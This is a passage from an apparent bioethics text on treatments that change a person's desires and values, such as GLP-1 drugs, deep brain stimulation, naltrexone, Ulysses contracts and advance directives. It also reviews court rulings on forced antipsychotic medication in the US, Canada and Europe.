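The third woman realised how much drive she had lost only after she stopped the drug for four weeks around an operation, restarted on a lower dose, and began to enjoy preparing food again. Three cases can't show how common this is. All three women also knew their dose, and one had come to the clinic after reading about the effect online. But the third woman's experience suggests that doctors who wait for complaints will miss some patients, as they may with emotional blunting on antidepressants.

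Larger studies are more reassuring about mental illness. Schifano's team cite a US Food and Drug Administration analysis of 91 trials, with more than 107,000 participants, that found no increase in depression or anxiety on GLP-1 drugs. But a person can lose interest in her hobbies without becoming depressed, so this finding doesn't settle whether the drugs reduce pleasure. Eli Lilly said in a Daily Herald story that it had no data to share on loss of pleasure.

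*Semaglutide and Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests the opposite. For 16 weeks, 72 people with depression took semaglutide or a placebo, and those on semaglutide became more willing to make a physical effort for larger rewards. Ciara McCabe, a neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, noted that the study was small and did not assess loss of pleasure. So far, there is good evidence that these drugs weaken some appetites, but too little to say how often they weaken ones the patient would rather keep.

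### Deep brain stimulation for addiction

Surgeons have also tried stimulating the nucleus accumbens to treat addiction. This is the reward region they target in some people with OCD. Interest grew partly from chance observations. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a woman who quit smoking and lost a good deal of weight after receiving stimulation for compulsive cleaning, though nobody could be sure that the stimulation was responsible.

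*Deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens in treatment-resistant alcohol use disorder* (Bach, Luderer and colleagues, 2023) reports the only randomised trial of deep brain stimulation for alcohol addiction, with 12 patients. The trial found no significant difference in continuous abstinence, its main outcome. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a 2026 review, still describes it as the clearest controlled evidence in the field, because the share of days without alcohol rose from 27.6 to 56.0 per cent over six months. With so few patients, one or two relapses could have changed the results.

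The stimulation may affect more than craving. Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, tested a 38-year-old man on a gambling task and found that he chose more cautiously with the device on. Caution may be welcome in someone whose addiction nearly killed him, but he had not asked for a different attitude to risk. Stimulation could also increase drinking, since Hadar, Vengeliene and colleagues (2016), in *Paradoxical augmented relapse in alcohol-dependent rats during deep-brain stimulation*, found that it made relapse worse in rats. Surgery is hard to justify for Colin while he has several drugs left to try.

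### Can someone addicted to heroin agree to be given it?

Some clinics prescribe heroin, under supervision, to people addicted to it. The philosopher Louis Charland argued that researchers should presume these patients unable to consent. Craigie and Davies, in *Problems of Control*, explain that he considers addiction compulsive and thinks the compulsion leads people to give too much weight to heroin's benefits relative to its risks. *An ethical defense of safer supply* adds that, for Charland, an inflated concern for drugs has displaced the addict's stable values. Tan's team made a similar claim about pathological values in anorexia. Craigie and Davies find Charland's reasoning strikingly similar to that of English judges in anorexia cases.

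Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reject this. According to *Shades of grey*, they hold that addictive desires are ordinary but especially strong desires for pleasure, and that only an irresistible desire would make a choice non-autonomous. They are right that a desire's strength alone doesn't invalidate consent, or nobody in severe pain could consent to an operation. But if Levy is right, even a resistible craving can distort a decision by changing what the person believes while deciding.

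Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, take the middle position that some people with heroin addiction can consent voluntarily and others can't. This fits the four-abilities model better than a presumption about everyone with the diagnosis does. An assessor should see the patient when he is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal, a condition that *Addiction and autonomy* assumes in discussing the problem. She could ask him why he prefers prescribed heroin to methadone, what he expects his week to look like, and what would make him leave the programme. If he says that methadone failed him twice and that he wants to stop stealing, he is weighing the options. If he brings every answer back to the next dose, Charland's worry applies to him.

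Without the clinic, a patient will probably go on using street heroin of unknown strength, so a doctor who excludes him for his own protection may put him in more danger. A craving for heroin is no reason to doubt a patient's request for naltrexone, because he is asking for the opposite of what he craves. But the request may still be doubtful if someone else has power over him.

### Naltrexone as the price of release or a job

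Suppose Sean is in prison for burglaries that paid for his heroin. A judge offers to release him six months early if he accepts monthly injections of long-acting naltrexone. If Sean is an unwilling addict, the injection clearly appeals to him because he can choose it when he is calm and can't undo its effect for about four weeks, even if his preferences reverse.

The offer is easier to defend if Sean would otherwise lawfully serve the six months, because it then gives him an extra option. If prisoners like him normally go free at this point, the judge is threatening to keep him in prison for refusing medicine. But even if the offer is fair, we can't infer much about what Sean wants from his accepting it. He may accept because he misses his children, while intending to use heroin as soon as the injections end. If so, the court has blocked a desire he still endorses.

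That could also kill him, because people lose their tolerance while they are not using opioids, and a dose Sean once took safely may be fatal when the naltrexone wears off. The injection also makes opioid painkillers less effective if he breaks a leg. Some American courts have been readier to accept naltrexone than methadone or buprenorphine because it isn't an opioid, a preference that is more moral than medical. A fairer scheme would let Sean choose among all three with a doctor who doesn't report to the judge, and wouldn't automatically send him back to prison for stopping one of them. Courts compel other treatments under different rules, but here the court pressures Sean to agree, so his choice needs these protections.

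An employer has a weaker claim than a court to require the injections, since it has no general responsibility for what its staff do at home. Its case is strongest for an anaesthetist who has recovered from opioid addiction and handles fentanyl every day, because a relapse would put her patients at risk. She might also prefer the injections to losing her career. A warehouse would have no comparable reason to require them for its packers. Even the hospital should first consider whether drug tests and having a colleague control the medicine cupboard would protect patients well enough.

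### Is taking a desire away always gentler than adding one?

Disulfiram, another approved treatment for alcohol addiction, makes people flush and vomit if they drink. It gives Colin a reason to fear drinking without reducing his craving. In Ainslie's formula, a penalty of 30 would reduce the drink's value from 50 to 20, as the anti-craving drug did, though the two evenings would feel very different to Colin. Older aversion therapies went further by pairing the taste of alcohol with nausea until the taste itself was disgusting. A treatment might also, in principle, give him a new value, such as a conviction that sobriety is noble.

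Removing the craving seems the least intrusive of these. Colin keeps the values that already made him condemn his drinking, and can use them to judge the result. If the treatment instead gave him a new value, he would be judging the treatment partly by that value, as Graham may be doing with his boldness.

But taking something away is not always gentler than adding something. Elena, a chef, takes semaglutide for diabetes and stops caring about food. The drug adds nothing to her, but it removes a desire that was central to her work and to how she looks after her family. She might reasonably envy Colin if he had chosen disulfiram, or even a lasting disgust for whisky that left his other pleasures intact. Sean's injections also only take something away, but they are more troubling than either of Colin's treatments if he accepted them just to get out of prison.

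In practice, too, it can be hard to tell whether a treatment removes a craving or creates an aversion. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* asks whether GLP-1 drugs work by changing reward, causing weight loss or producing an aversion. In the Copenhagen trial, 24 per cent of people on semaglutide reported an aversion to food, against 2 per cent on placebo. Klausen's team doubt that side effects such as nausea explain the drop in drinking, because the side effects mostly passed.

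New values aren't necessarily sinister, either. If Colin joins a group of former drinkers and realizes from their stories how much his daughter has been relying on him, he has acquired a value through reasons he could have rejected. A drug that produced the same devotion to her overnight would be harder to accept, however good the result.

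## Earlier wishes against present wishes

If a drug gave Colin that devotion to his daughter overnight, he would probably defend it the next morning, because a devoted father thinks devotion is worth having. The evening before, he might have turned the drug down, preferring to win her back in his own way. Graham, when he was cautious, would have been just as unwilling to become bold, and Mei, when she was most ill, would have refused the treatment she is now glad of. In each case the earlier and later person disagree about the change because each judges it by values the other lacks. A doctor can't settle the disagreement by asking the patient, because the answer depends on whether she asks before or after the change.

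Philosophers have argued about this most thoroughly in connection with dementia, where the later person will never recover enough to answer the earlier one.

### Margo's pneumonia

Margo was a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, described by a medical student who visited her. She was always cheerful and read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably cure her. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains that Dworkin thinks ignoring her directive would be crueler than letting her die.

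Dworkin's argument uses the distinction between experiential and critical interests that Glannon applied to the Dutch Parkinson's patient. Experiential interests lapse when a person can no longer enjoy something, so an old woman doesn't benefit from being given the dolls she loved as a child. Critical interests can outlast the person's awareness of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who cares about preserving his wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo still has an interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia, although she no longer understands it. She has also lost the ability to run her life by her own convictions, so she can't form a new critical interest to replace it. Philosophers call the authority of wishes a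 person formed while competent precedent autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser replies that a decision about treatment can affect only the present and the future. The patient enjoys her days now, and letting her die can't improve her past. Dresser also argues that Margo may no longer be the person who signed the directive. This argument is weaker, because a woman who still picks up her mystery novels may not have declined enough to break the chain of psychological connections that identity depends on in Parfit's account.

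Agnieszka Jaworska accepts Dworkin's idea that a person's present interests lose their authority below some threshold of ability, but she puts the threshold lower. She argues that running one's own life takes two abilities, holding values and working out how to act on them. Alzheimer's disease often damages the second ability first, because a patient whose short-term memory is failing can't keep track of her circumstances. She may still believe that her family matters and that it is good to help people. Jaworska thinks that as long as the patient can value things in this way, others should treat her according to her present values, and whoever makes decisions for her should help her act on them. Harcarik and colleagues use a related ability as a test of capacity in anorexia.

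Suppose Margo gets upset whenever another resident is left out of an activity, and says it isn't right. Jaworska would say this shows that Margo still has values, so her earlier directive would no longer settle whether she gets antibiotics. If Margo only enjoyed her food and music, the directive would settle it, on Jaworska's view. Seana Shiffrin would protect Margo even then, because she thinks anyone who can still choose one thing over another has a will that deserves respect.

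Dworkin's boat example shows that we can serve a past interest, but not how much that interest should count against a life, since nobody has to die to preserve the boat. Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions her unpublished argument that a patient's interest in surviving can prevail even below the threshold, because a period of senility does only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well. If Margo is as contented as she looks, that argument seems right.

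Most legal systems are closer to Dworkin's view. *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven jurisdictions and found that all of them let people refuse life-sustaining treatment in an advance directive. In England and Wales, the person must state in writing that the refusal applies even if her life is at risk. But these directives aren't meant to override patients who can still indicate to some extent what they want. If Margo asked the nurse to make her better, her doctors would have to consider whether her request indicated what she wanted.

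Dworkin gives the earlier person authority because she was more capable. His argument therefore doesn't give the cautious Graham authority over the bold Graham, who can still form convictions and act on them.

### Advance requests for euthanasia

People who sign a directive like Margo's ask doctors to withhold treatment. Some people with early dementia go further and ask that a doctor end their life when the disease reaches a certain stage.

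Dutch law has allowed doctors to act on such a written request since 2002, even if the patient has since lost capacity. The usual criteria for euthanasia still apply. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) lists them: the request must be voluntary and well considered, the suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and a second, independent doctor must agree. A contented Margo would not qualify, whatever she had written, because she isn't suffering unbearably.

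In 2016 a Dutch nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman whose directive asked for euthanasia when she thought the time had come. By then she could no longer make that judgment, and when people raised the subject she sometimes said that she didn't want to die yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and her relatives held her when she tried to get up during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2020. It ruled that doctors may interpret an unclear directive in the light of other evidence about what the patient wanted. They must also consider what the patient says and does now, which may show that the request no longer applies.

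Canada's federal criminal law requires patients to consent immediately before an assisted death. Since 2021, patients whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable have been able to waive this final consent if they have already been approved and may lose capacity before their chosen date. The waiver fails if they resist by words, sounds or gestures. It is little use to someone newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease who wants to set conditions for several years ahead. Quebec began accepting such requests in October 2024, although the federal law had not changed, and told its prosecutors not to charge doctors who followed the province's rules. The patient must describe the symptoms that should trigger the request, and doctors must later find that she appears to be suffering unbearably and must respect any refusal.

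Dutch doctors therefore have more room to decide that a patient's resistance is only confusion. Under the Canadian approach, a woman who is frightened by a stranger with a needle may lose the death she carefully planned. But it is the safer rule, because nobody can correct the mistake if a doctor misreads her resistance and ends her life.

### Binding oneself before the next episode

People with bipolar disorder usually recover from an episode and then have to live with what they did during it. Some therefore write a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, which instructs doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse. In the Greek myth, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released while he could hear the Sirens.

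In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. Jessica, as they call her, was a widow in her fifties with two dependent children and a new job she was afraid of losing. She had been in hospital four times. She knew that when manic she spent heavily, invited strangers into her life and stopped taking one drug because it made her gain weight. She wrote that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic", and described how staff could tell that she had lost capacity. When asked what they should do if she later disagreed, she said they should follow the plan, because it was "me being my best friend".

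She did disagree as her next episode got worse, telling staff to disregard the document because she had written it while depressed. The objection had some basis, since her clinicians had postponed one of the drafting meetings because she was depressed. But the final version included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity and a note in her own words about her recovery. Staff detained her under the Mental Health Act. In an interview almost a year later, she stood by her original instructions and wanted to keep them, though she asked that police attend a future assessment only if necessary.

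Stephenson's team chose this case partly because it showed self-binding so clearly and Jessica was keen to publish her story, so it can't show how often such directives turn out well. But many people with the diagnosis like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on a British charity's mailing list. Of the 932 with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 (82 per cent) were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of these supporters said that illness distorted their thinking.

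Of the 65 who were against self-binding, 26 believed their thinking when unwell could be valid. One enjoyed being manic and felt productive, but expected that no psychiatrist would ever believe it. Others saw self-binding as a violation of their rights. Thirty-six per cent of the supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents, so support did not come only from people who had never experienced compulsion.

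These percentages probably overstate the support. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list responded, and the question began by saying that "some people think" self-binding is a good idea. It also asked about respecting an advance care plan in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of a plan that refused treatment. Gergel and colleagues still give good reason to doubt that doctors always want compulsory treatment and patients always oppose it.

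The Netherlands has the most developed law on self-binding directives. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), a person aged 16 or over writes the directive with the professional who treats them, and an independent physician confirms their capacity. The directive states which circumstances should trigger treatment, what the treatment should be and how long it may last. To revoke it, the person must meet the same conditions as for writing it, so someone who has lost capacity during an episode can't cancel it. When the circumstances arise, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge must authorise the treatment.

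That last step can take more than four weeks, which is too slow to catch an episode early. Nauta and Meynen (2025) report in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that critics have called the underlying law a "bureaucratic monster". In an interview study, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note that few Dutch patients complete a directive and that clinicians rarely rely on one for compulsory care.

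In Washington State, people who write an advance directive choose whether they can revoke it while incapacitated. The state legislature's *RCW 71.32.050* lets them consent in advance to as many as 14 days in hospital. Virginia also lets people consent in advance to treatment they later object to, if a health professional certifies that they understand what this means. In Germany, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors even when the patient is in hospital involuntarily, but patients cannot leave instructions for doctors to treat them by force under conditions they choose.

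England and Wales have no specific law on self-binding, so the professionals who detained Jessica could consult her directive but weren't obliged to act on it. She wrote it in a London pilot described in *Preparing for Mental Health Act reform* (Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues, 2022). The team offered 36 people a crisis document with a self-binding option. Seventeen drafted one and 13 completed it, with an average of 38 minutes' help with drafting and a 78-minute meeting with clinicians. That is a modest amount of time if the document is used, but only two of the at least 13 professionals Jessica dealt with during her crisis used hers to plan her treatment. Both were psychiatrists who had worked in a team involved in the project.

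South London's mental health trust has since begun offering advance choice documents, which record a patient's wishes for future care, as part of routine treatment. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews showing that such documents can reduce detentions by up to a quarter. The documents need not include self-binding, and they may help partly because a patient and her doctors agree on a plan before anyone has to use force.

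### What a patient's thanks can prove

Most people treated against their will have written no directive. Doctors often defend the treatment by saying that the patient will be grateful later. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone developed this defence into what is now called the "thank you" theory. As Stephenson and colleagues summarise it, coercion can be justified if a patient needs treatment, loses capacity, regains it, and then approves of the coercion. This later approval is called retrospective endorsement.

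Many patients do approve, though far from all. When Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed up people admitted by compulsion in England, 40 per cent of those interviewed a year later thought the admission had been justified. In a later study, the share who thought so after three months ranged from 46 to 86 per cent across eleven European countries. Gareth Owen and colleagues found approval in 83 per cent of patients who had regained capacity. Patients who were still angry may have been less willing to be interviewed, so the true figures could be lower. Doctors also have to decide before they know which patients will approve. Even if two-thirds eventually do, the doctors will have coerced the other third without the justification the theory requires.

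A patient's approval beforehand and afterwards can be combined in four ways.

| | Approves afterwards | Does not approve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approved beforehand | Jessica, who asked for treatment in her directive | Frank, who accepted an antidepressant and wishes he hadn't |
| Did not approve beforehand | Mei, who refused to eat, and Graham, who never asked to be bold | Daniel, who neither wanted nor likes his urge to gamble |

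Jessica's treatment is the easiest to defend, because she approved of it before it could influence her opinion. She had been taking psychiatric drugs for years, though, so even her earlier opinion was not wholly independent of treatment. Frank's agreement gave his doctor permission to prescribe, but his regret is a reason to warn future patients. Daniel's own judgment does not support his new urge at all, so his neurologist should try to remove it.

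Mei and Graham are in the same cell of the table because both now approve of a change that their earlier selves would have rejected, though few people would judge them alike. Mei may have recovered her insight. Starvation had narrowed her attention to food and weight, and once she was eating she could think properly again about her friends and her degree. But her treatment may also have produced her gratitude. She spent months among staff who praised her for describing the illness as something separate from herself, and who let her go home once she agreed with them. Her gratitude cannot show that the recovered Mei is the better judge, because we would already have to assume that she is in order to treat it as insight.

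As a hypothetical example, suppose a compulsory treatment is equally likely to have been good or bad for a patient. If 80 per cent of patients who benefit thank their doctors, and only 20 per cent of those who don't benefit do so, her thanks raise the chance that it was good for her from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose the treatment also makes people easier to please, so that 70 per cent of those who don't benefit thank their doctors too. Her thanks then raise the chance only to 53 per cent. If a pill's sole effect were to make people glad they had taken it, everyone would give thanks for it, and their thanks would be no evidence that it had been good for them.

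Clinicians can reduce the problem by telling the patient how her approval came about and checking whether she still approves. Mei could read her clinical notes, including those on how therapists taught her to talk about her illness. She might decide that some of that language was never hers but that she still wants her friends more than she wants to be thin. If she could also explain why, her approval would count for more. But Graham already knows that the current made him bold, and he doesn't mind. A treatment that changes someone's values may also stop her caring where they came from, as in De Marco's example of the woman made miserly. This check can therefore expose approval that depends on ignorance, but we can't use it to show that the remaining approval is trustworthy.

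Withdrawing the treatment is a more demanding check. Kramer's patient Tess passed it when she asked for Prozac again after he had weaned her off it. She may have been reacting partly to withdrawal or returning depression, but she wasn't asking because the drug had made her content. A failure is harder to interpret. If someone with bipolar disorder stops her medication, becomes manic and then denounces the medication, either the drug was producing her approval or the illness has taken it away. The same difficulty arises when a DBS patient's views differ with the device on and off. For Mei, withdrawal would mean leaving the clinic and managing her own meals. If she is still glad of the treatment after a year of this, the staff can no longer be rewarding her for saying so. The check wasn't possible for Nadia, because nobody can withdraw a psychedelic experience.

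The remaining check is whether the same reasoning would also justify the opposite change. Imagine a clinic that trained healthy students to value thinness above everything else. Some of them would later be proud of their discipline and grateful to the staff. If later gratitude were enough to justify treating Mei, it would also justify what the clinic did. Anyone who wants to defend Mei's treatment but not the clinic needs another reason, such as the danger to her life, the interests she had before she fell ill, or the number of things she can now care about and do. These reasons don't justify the clinic, and her doctors could have given them before she was grateful for the treatment.

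Graham does worse on this check. A different setting might have made a daring man careful, and that man would then have thanked his neurologist for his savings. He would be as sincere as Graham, and she couldn't tell from either man's gratitude which setting was better. But as long as Graham has capacity, she needs his consent to reduce his boldness.

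## When the law allows forced medication

A neurologist can't reduce Graham's boldness without his consent, but a psychiatrist in a prison or secure hospital can sometimes inject an antipsychotic drug into a patient who understands what it does and refuses it. Judges have had to decide when this is lawful and how altering a person's mind by force harms them.

### More than an ordinary medicine

Doctors prescribe antipsychotics mainly for schizophrenia and mania. The drugs mostly work by blocking dopamine receptors. A man who is sure his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts may stop believing it after some weeks on an antipsychotic, or may half believe it but no longer care. But dopamine also makes things seem interesting and worth pursuing, so the drug may leave him slow, listless or indifferent to people he loves. His doctors may not be able to tell whether the drug is the cause, because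 schizophrenia often dulls emotion and motivation too.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington et al. v. Harper* (1990), these drugs alter the brain's chemistry to change a patient's "cognitive processes". The judgment also describes physical risks, the best known of which is tardive dyskinesia, a condition that causes uncontrollable movements, especially of the face, and can be permanent. The Court put the rate at 10 to 25 per cent of patients, with mostly mild cases, though that figure is for older drugs.

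In a brief quoted in *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that the mental health produced by antipsychotic medication is "no more inauthentic or alien to the patient" than the physical health produced by penicillin. The comparison is fair for a patient who has stopped hearing terrifying voices and feels like himself again. It is less convincing for one who has also lost interest in other people, because penicillin doesn't change what a patient cares about.

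### Dangerous prisoners and medicated defendants

In 1982, Walter Harper, who was in prison in Washington State for robbery, refused to keep taking antipsychotics. No court had found him incompetent. He told a hearing that he would rather die than take the drugs, and said, "you are burning me out of my life". He had a record of at least 20 serious assaults, and his doctors thought he was more violent without the medication.

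Harper argued that before forcing the drugs on him, the state should have to prove that he was incompetent and that he would have agreed to them if he were competent. The U.S. Supreme Court held instead that a state may force the drugs on a seriously mentally ill prisoner, even if he is competent to make the decision, as long as he is a danger to himself or others and the drugs serve his medical interests.

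The Court also allowed a prison committee to make the decision instead of a judge, provided that none of its members was currently treating the prisoner. It doubted that outsiders would be stricter. In the studies it cited, independent psychiatrists approved forced medication in 95 per cent of cases in Oregon and every case in Ohio, while internal reviewers in two states approved 67 and 75 per cent. These figures support the Court's doubt, but they also suggest that both kinds of reviewer usually approve doctors' requests.

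While awaiting trial for a murder in Las Vegas, David Riggins asked a jail psychiatrist for help with voices and poor sleep. By the time of his trial, he was taking 800 milligrams a day of the antipsychotic Mellaril. One psychiatrist testified that "you can tranquilize an elephant" with that dose. Riggins was pleading insanity and asked to stop the drug until the trial ended so that jurors could see his "true mental state". The judge refused without giving reasons, and the jury convicted Riggins and sentenced him to death.

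The jurors needed to know what Riggins had been like on the night of the killing, when he was not taking an antipsychotic. They didn't need to decide which Riggins was the real one, though his phrase sounds like a claim about authenticity. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had never found that he needed the medication, and because it might have affected his testimony or his ability to follow the trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, said that medicating a defendant to change his behaviour was like tampering with evidence. Jurors watch a defendant's face throughout a trial and may mistake blankness caused by medication for a lack of remorse.

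### Medication for the sake of a trial

In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court set four requirements for medicating a defendant solely to make him competent for trial, and said that cases meeting them might be rare. Charles Sell, a dentist charged with fraud and later with attempted murder, was too mentally ill to stand trial. The lower courts had ruled that he wasn't dangerous inside the institution, so the government could not rely on *Harper*.

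Suppose Victor, a 50-year-old bookkeeper, faces trial for stealing $600,000 from a children's charity. He believes his lawyer is an actor hired by the charity, so he won't discuss the case with her. A judge has found him incompetent to stand trial, meaning he can't understand the proceedings or help his lawyer well enough to be tried. He has spent ten months in a secure hospital without threatening anyone, and he refuses antipsychotics because he thinks they would make him docile.

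The judge should first ask whether there is another ground for treating him, such as danger, a grave risk to his health, or incapacity to decide about the drugs. If there is none, the government must satisfy her on four points.

1. **Important government interests are at stake.** A serious property crime can be enough. But Victor's ten months in hospital would count towards any sentence, so the interest is weaker if he would probably serve only a year.
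2. **The drugs will significantly further those interests.** They must be substantially likely to make him competent, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that seriously interfere with his defence. An expert in Sell's case thought that medication rarely helps delusional disorder, which may be what Victor has.
3. **Forced medication is necessary.** The judge must consider whether a less intrusive treatment would work about as well. Before allowing injections, she must also consider a milder method, such as ordering him to take tablets and holding him in contempt if he refuses.
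4. **The drugs are medically appropriate.** They must be in Victor's medical interest, given his condition. This will be harder to show if he has lived contentedly with odd beliefs for twenty years.

On these facts the judge should probably refuse, at least until someone has tried giving Victor a new lawyer and talking therapy. If he were accused of murder and had recovered quickly on the same drug five years earlier, she would probably approve. His fear of becoming docile would matter if docility stopped him from following the trial. Docility might also count as a medical side effect, but none of the four requirements makes his fear a reason in itself to refuse.

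Psychiatric News reported that the psychiatrists' brief in Sell's case stressed that the newer drugs had much less troublesome side effects. If that is true, the second requirement is easier to meet than it was in Riggins's case, but a judge still needs evidence about the particular drug and dose.

### How often the drugs restore competence

Most defendants sent for treatment in the United States become competent to stand trial. Palo Alto University's *Are we restoring competency, competently?* summarises a research review that found a restoration rate of 81 per cent and a median stay of about 147 days. In *Do antipsychotic medications work*, a study of 3,166 patients, hospitals discharged about 86 per cent as restored. But 98.8 per cent of the patients admitted as incompetent left on an antipsychotic, so the study had almost no comparison group. *An Assessment of the Quality of Competence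 Restoration Research* (2024) rates most studies in the field as only fair and calls for controlled designs.

These figures also don't separate patients who refused the drugs from those who accepted them. *The Connecticut Experience with Sell Legislation* (Norko, Cotterell and Hollis, 2020) separates the two groups. Connecticut admitted 1,455 defendants for restoration between 2005 and 2011. For 177 of them, the hospital asked a probate court to appoint a conservator, who could consent to medication on the patient's behalf. The court agreed in 160 cases, and 118 of those patients (74 per cent) became competent.

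Norko and colleagues also estimate how often doctors were wrong to say that a patient needed medication. In eight cases the court refused and the hospital didn't apply again to either court. Seven of those patients became competent anyway, at least one of them after taking some medication. The researchers divide seven by all 177 petitions and get an error rate of 3.9 per cent. That is too low, because nobody learned whether the patients who received forced medication would have recovered without it. Seven out of eight would also be misleading, since the court may have refused because those patients were less ill. Still, the seven recoveries are a reason for judges to ask for evidence when a doctor says that only medication will work.

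In the same seven years, the hospital used Connecticut's own version of the *Sell* test only five times, each time after the probate court had refused. This roughly follows the U.S. Supreme Court's advice that judges look at other grounds first. As a result, most patients never get the benefit of the four requirements. A Connecticut conservator must consider the patient's preferences and religious views, but no one has to show that the alleged crime is serious enough to justify the drugs.

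### Making a prisoner fit for execution

Since 1986 the US Constitution has barred states from executing a prisoner who is too mentally ill to understand that he is about to die and why. If he recovers enough to understand this, the state can execute him.

Michael Perry, who had killed five members of his family in Louisiana, was competent to be executed only while on antipsychotics. In *State v. Perry* (1992), the Louisiana Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force the drugs on him in order to execute him. It held that doing so would be cruel punishment and a violation of his privacy under the state's constitution, and that it was not medical treatment. Louisiana could execute him only if he became competent without forced medication.

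A federal appeals court reached the opposite result in *Singleton v. Norris* (2003), by six votes to five. Arkansas had medicated Charles Singleton under the *Harper* rule because he was dangerous. He argued that once the state had set an execution date, the drugs were no longer in his medical interest. The majority replied that the drugs controlled his psychosis with few side effects, and that his medical interest didn't depend on the execution. A dissenting judge wrote that drug-induced sanity was not true sanity, because the drugs only muted Singleton's illness. Arkansas executed him in January 2004.

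The dissenting judge's argument that sanity isn't real if it depends on a drug is weaker than it seems, because it implies that millions of people who are well on medication aren't really well. The stronger objection is that doctors normally judge a treatment by what it does for the patient's life, and treating Singleton helped the state execute him. But stopping the drugs might have left him terrified and deluded for years. Arkansas could have avoided both outcomes by commuting his sentence to life imprisonment and continuing to treat him.

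### The physicist who refused

Scott Starson had no formal training in physics, but physicists respected his work and he had published with a Stanford professor. He also had bipolar disorder, and a Canadian court had sent him to hospital after finding him not criminally responsible for making death threats. He refused antipsychotics because earlier drugs had slowed his thinking, and he thought life without his research would be worse than death.

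Under Ontario law, a patient can refuse treatment if he can understand the relevant information and appreciate the likely consequences of his decision. A review board found that Starson lacked this capacity, mainly because he denied being ill. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, six to three. The majority held that a patient doesn't have to accept his doctors' diagnosis as long as he can recognise that the condition may be affecting him, and Starson admitted that his mind worked differently from other people's. The majority also thought the board had let its view of his best interests influence its finding. The dissenting judges thought the board could reasonably conclude that he didn't appreciate how unlikely he was to return to physics without treatment.

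Starson's refusal kept him off the drugs, but he remained in hospital. By 2005 he was so deluded that he had almost stopped eating and drinking. The board then found him incapable, and he improved after his doctors medicated him. His decline supports the dissenting judges' worry that a man who refused drugs to protect his work might lose the work to his illness. It doesn't prove that the court was wrong in 2003, because capacity can change.

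### England, Strasbourg and the United Nations

An English patient with Starson's capacity would have had less control over his treatment. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can medicate a detained patient for his mental disorder for three months even if he has capacity and refuses. After that, they need his consent or a certificate from an independent second-opinion doctor.

The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law in October 2025, shortens this period to two months. If a patient with capacity refuses a drug, or has validly refused it in advance, doctors will need a compelling reason to give it and an independent doctor's certificate, except in an emergency. Clinicians will also have to consider the patient's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Doctors will still be able to override a refusal, whereas in Ontario it is final. The government plans to phase in the reform over about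 ten years.

The European Court of Human Rights has focused mostly on evidence and safeguards. In *Herczegfalvy v. Austria* (1992), it ruled that medically necessary treatment is not inhuman or degrading, but that the necessity must be convincingly shown. In *X v. Finland* (2012), it found that Finland had violated the rights of a paediatrician whom doctors had medicated by force. Under Finnish law, an order to keep her in hospital automatically allowed forced medication, and she could not ask a court to review the medication separately.

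The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities might prohibit forced medication altogether. It guarantees disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors it concluded that poor decision-making ability can never justify taking a decision away from someone, and that states must abolish forced psychiatric treatment. The committee said states should support people in deciding for themselves and, where that fails, follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences.

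Governments and many psychiatrists dispute this reading. The convention doesn't explicitly mention forced treatment, and the committee's interpretations are not binding. Countries such as Australia and Norway declared when they joined that they understood the convention to allow compulsory treatment as a last resort. The committee is right that doctors have often used a diagnosis as an excuse to ignore people, but a total ban would have left Starson to starve in 2005 if no one could persuade him to eat. Following a person's "will and preferences" also gives little guidance for someone like Jessica, whose directive asked for treatment that she refused once she was manic.

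### Whether a changed mind counts as a harm

The American majorities considered danger, medical need, less intrusive alternatives and the fairness of the trial. They did not treat personality change as a harm in itself. Justice John Paul Stevens came closest to doing so in his *Harper* dissent, writing that drugging someone "to alter the will and the mind" deprives him of liberty in the most fundamental sense. Harper also claimed that the drugs violated his freedom of speech, but the justices didn't consider this because the state court had not ruled on it.

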